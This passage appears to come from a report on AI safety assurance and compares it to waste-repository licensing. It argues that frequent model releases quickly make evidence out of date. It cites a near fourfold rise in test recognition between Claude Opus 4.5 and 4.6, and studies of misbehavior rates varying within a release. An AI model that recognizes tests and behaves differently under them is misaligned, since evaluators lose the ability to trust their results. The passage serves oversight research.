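Frequent releases are another difficulty because they can quickly make evidence out of date. An AI developer may replace a system within months, whereas a salt bed changes little between one WIPP application and the next. If a developer had used Claude Opus 4.5's rate of recognizing tests to estimate Opus 4.6's, the estimate would have been too low by a factor of nearly four. Lee and colleagues add that a company using another firm's AI system may not control when it changes, or even know that it has.

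The list of rival models may remain useful after the evidence about any one system is out of date, so a developer could keep the list and reassess each entry at every release. That may not be often enough, because Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates often varied more within a release than between consecutive releases, perhaps partly because OpenAI changed the system's instructions. A developer could also review the list after any fine-tuning, change of instructions or unexpected rise in failures.
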